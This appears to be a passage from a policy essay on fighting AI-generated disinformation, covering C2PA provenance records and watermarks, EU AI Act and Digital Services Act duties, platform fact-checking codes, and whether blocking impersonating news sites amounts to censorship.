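Provenance records are meant to verify genuine content. Under C2PA, an industry standard, a camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record of a file's origin and edits. Software can detect tampering with the record. A photograph with a valid record can still mislead, since someone can stage the scene or write a false caption. The record is also often lost when someone takes a screenshot or a platform strips the file's metadata.

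Such records are most useful once nearly all genuine content carries them. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 news photographs are fake and that no fake has a valid record. If 10% of the genuine photographs have records, 8,910 genuine photographs and 100 fakes lack them. Only 1.1% of the photographs without records are fake, so a missing record is little reason for suspicion. If 99% of the genuine photographs have records, only 99 lack them, and about half of all photographs without records are fake. A genuine photograph from an old phone that can't create records will then look as suspicious as a fake.

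Software hides watermarks in the image or sound itself, so they can survive some copying that removes a separate record. A study published in May by the European Commission (2026) compares signatures, plain metadata and watermarks for images and video, and finds trade-offs between effectiveness, privacy, cost and how well systems work together. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content combines several methods so that one mark may remain if another is lost.

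### What European law now requires

The EU regulates AI-generated fake content mainly through the Digital Services Act, which covers platforms, and the AI Act, which covers the companies that make AI systems and those who use them professionally.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and civic discourse | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | 2023 for the first ones designated |
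| Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Providers of chatbots and similar systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Providers of generative AI systems | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest | Professional users of AI systems | 2 August 2026 |

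The December date comes from a July amendment, published on EUR-Lex, that gave older AI systems four extra months. The other AI Act duties in the table applied in August without a grace period. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The disclosure duties have large exceptions. The Act does not cover someone who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and posts it on social media, unless they do so as part of regular paid activity. The law, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 50*, also exempts AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A small news outlet that properly reviewed a "Bogus Bylines" article would therefore probably not have to label it, though correcting only the grammar would not count as a review.

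Covert operators who fall under the disclosure duty will presumably ignore it, because a label would defeat their purpose. The duty on AI providers matters more, since it applies whatever the user intends. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed the code on marking, and the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft among those that accepted the code's section for providers. But as with OpenAI's monitoring, a careful operator can get around this duty by running a freely available model and removing the marks.

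Under the DSA, platforms can choose how to reduce their risks. One option listed in the law, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, is to mark deepfakes prominently and let users report them. Another is to follow the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. The Commission accepts this as a possible way to meet the duty to reduce risks, and auditors check compliance each year. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* reports that Google, YouTube and LinkedIn dropped the code's fact-checking commitments. Google argued that fact-checking was not a suitable way to reduce the risk on Search and YouTube.

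EU DisinfoLab (2026) criticises that code for never defining success. Platforms report how many posts they labelled and how many accounts they banned, but those figures only measure activity. Stopping ten harmful incidents could be an excellent or a poor result, depending on whether there would otherwise have been ten or a hundred. EU DisinfoLab would rather measure whether disinformation actors lose reach, revenue and influence.

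This criticism applies to prediction 6 as a whole. Researchers could tell that spam was falling because they could measure it as a share of all email. No comparable figure exists for disinformation, so nobody can say whether platforms have reduced it to a tolerable level, or what a tolerable level would be. The prediction holds best for disinformation that resembles spam and phishing, such as bulk fake accounts, lookalike websites and fraudulent advertisements.

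Enforcement of the DSA has followed the same pattern. The fine against X was the Commission's first under the act. Its wider investigation of the platform began in December 2023 and covers information manipulation, and it was still open when eucrim reported on the fine. Showing that a badge misleads people about an account is easier than showing that a platform has done too little about political falsehoods.

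### Whether blocking by internet providers is censorship

Critics object that internet providers who block disinformation are censoring speech, and for much of what people call disinformation, they are right. If a provider blocks a site because its articles are false, customers lose access to speech that may be lawful, and they can't easily check the decision without seeing the articles. Mazurczyk and colleagues would block only domains "verified" as sources of disinformation, but they don't specify who would verify them. In many countries that power would probably go to a government that the blocked sites criticise.

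The objection is much weaker for impersonation. One test for impersonation is whether the operator could get the site unblocked by changing its name and design while keeping every article. The owner of the cloned newspaper page could do so and publish the same invented story about the minister under an honest name. The block would stop the owner from posing as the newspaper, but it would not stop anyone from making the accusation. The EU's ban on RT fails this test because it applies whatever the channel reports. Its defenders need a different argument, such as that the channel is a tool of a government waging war.

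The DSA mostly avoids ordering anyone to block lawful falsehoods. Enarsson explains in *Countering ‘Lawful but Awful’ Disinformation Online* that the EU tries to avoid censoring content by requiring platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. Critics can reply that this leaves the censorship to companies, since a platform facing a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover may remove lawful posts to be safe. *Article 35* requires platforms to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights. That helps only if regulators examine wrongful removals as closely as viral falsehoods, and wrongful removals are harder for outsiders to see.

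A provider that blocks impersonating sites should still publish a list of the sites it blocks, tell their owners and let them appeal to a court. But a court may take weeks to approve a block, and an operation like Doppelgänger can register another address in minutes. Providers could instead block a cloned site immediately and restore access after a few days unless a court confirms that it is an imitation.
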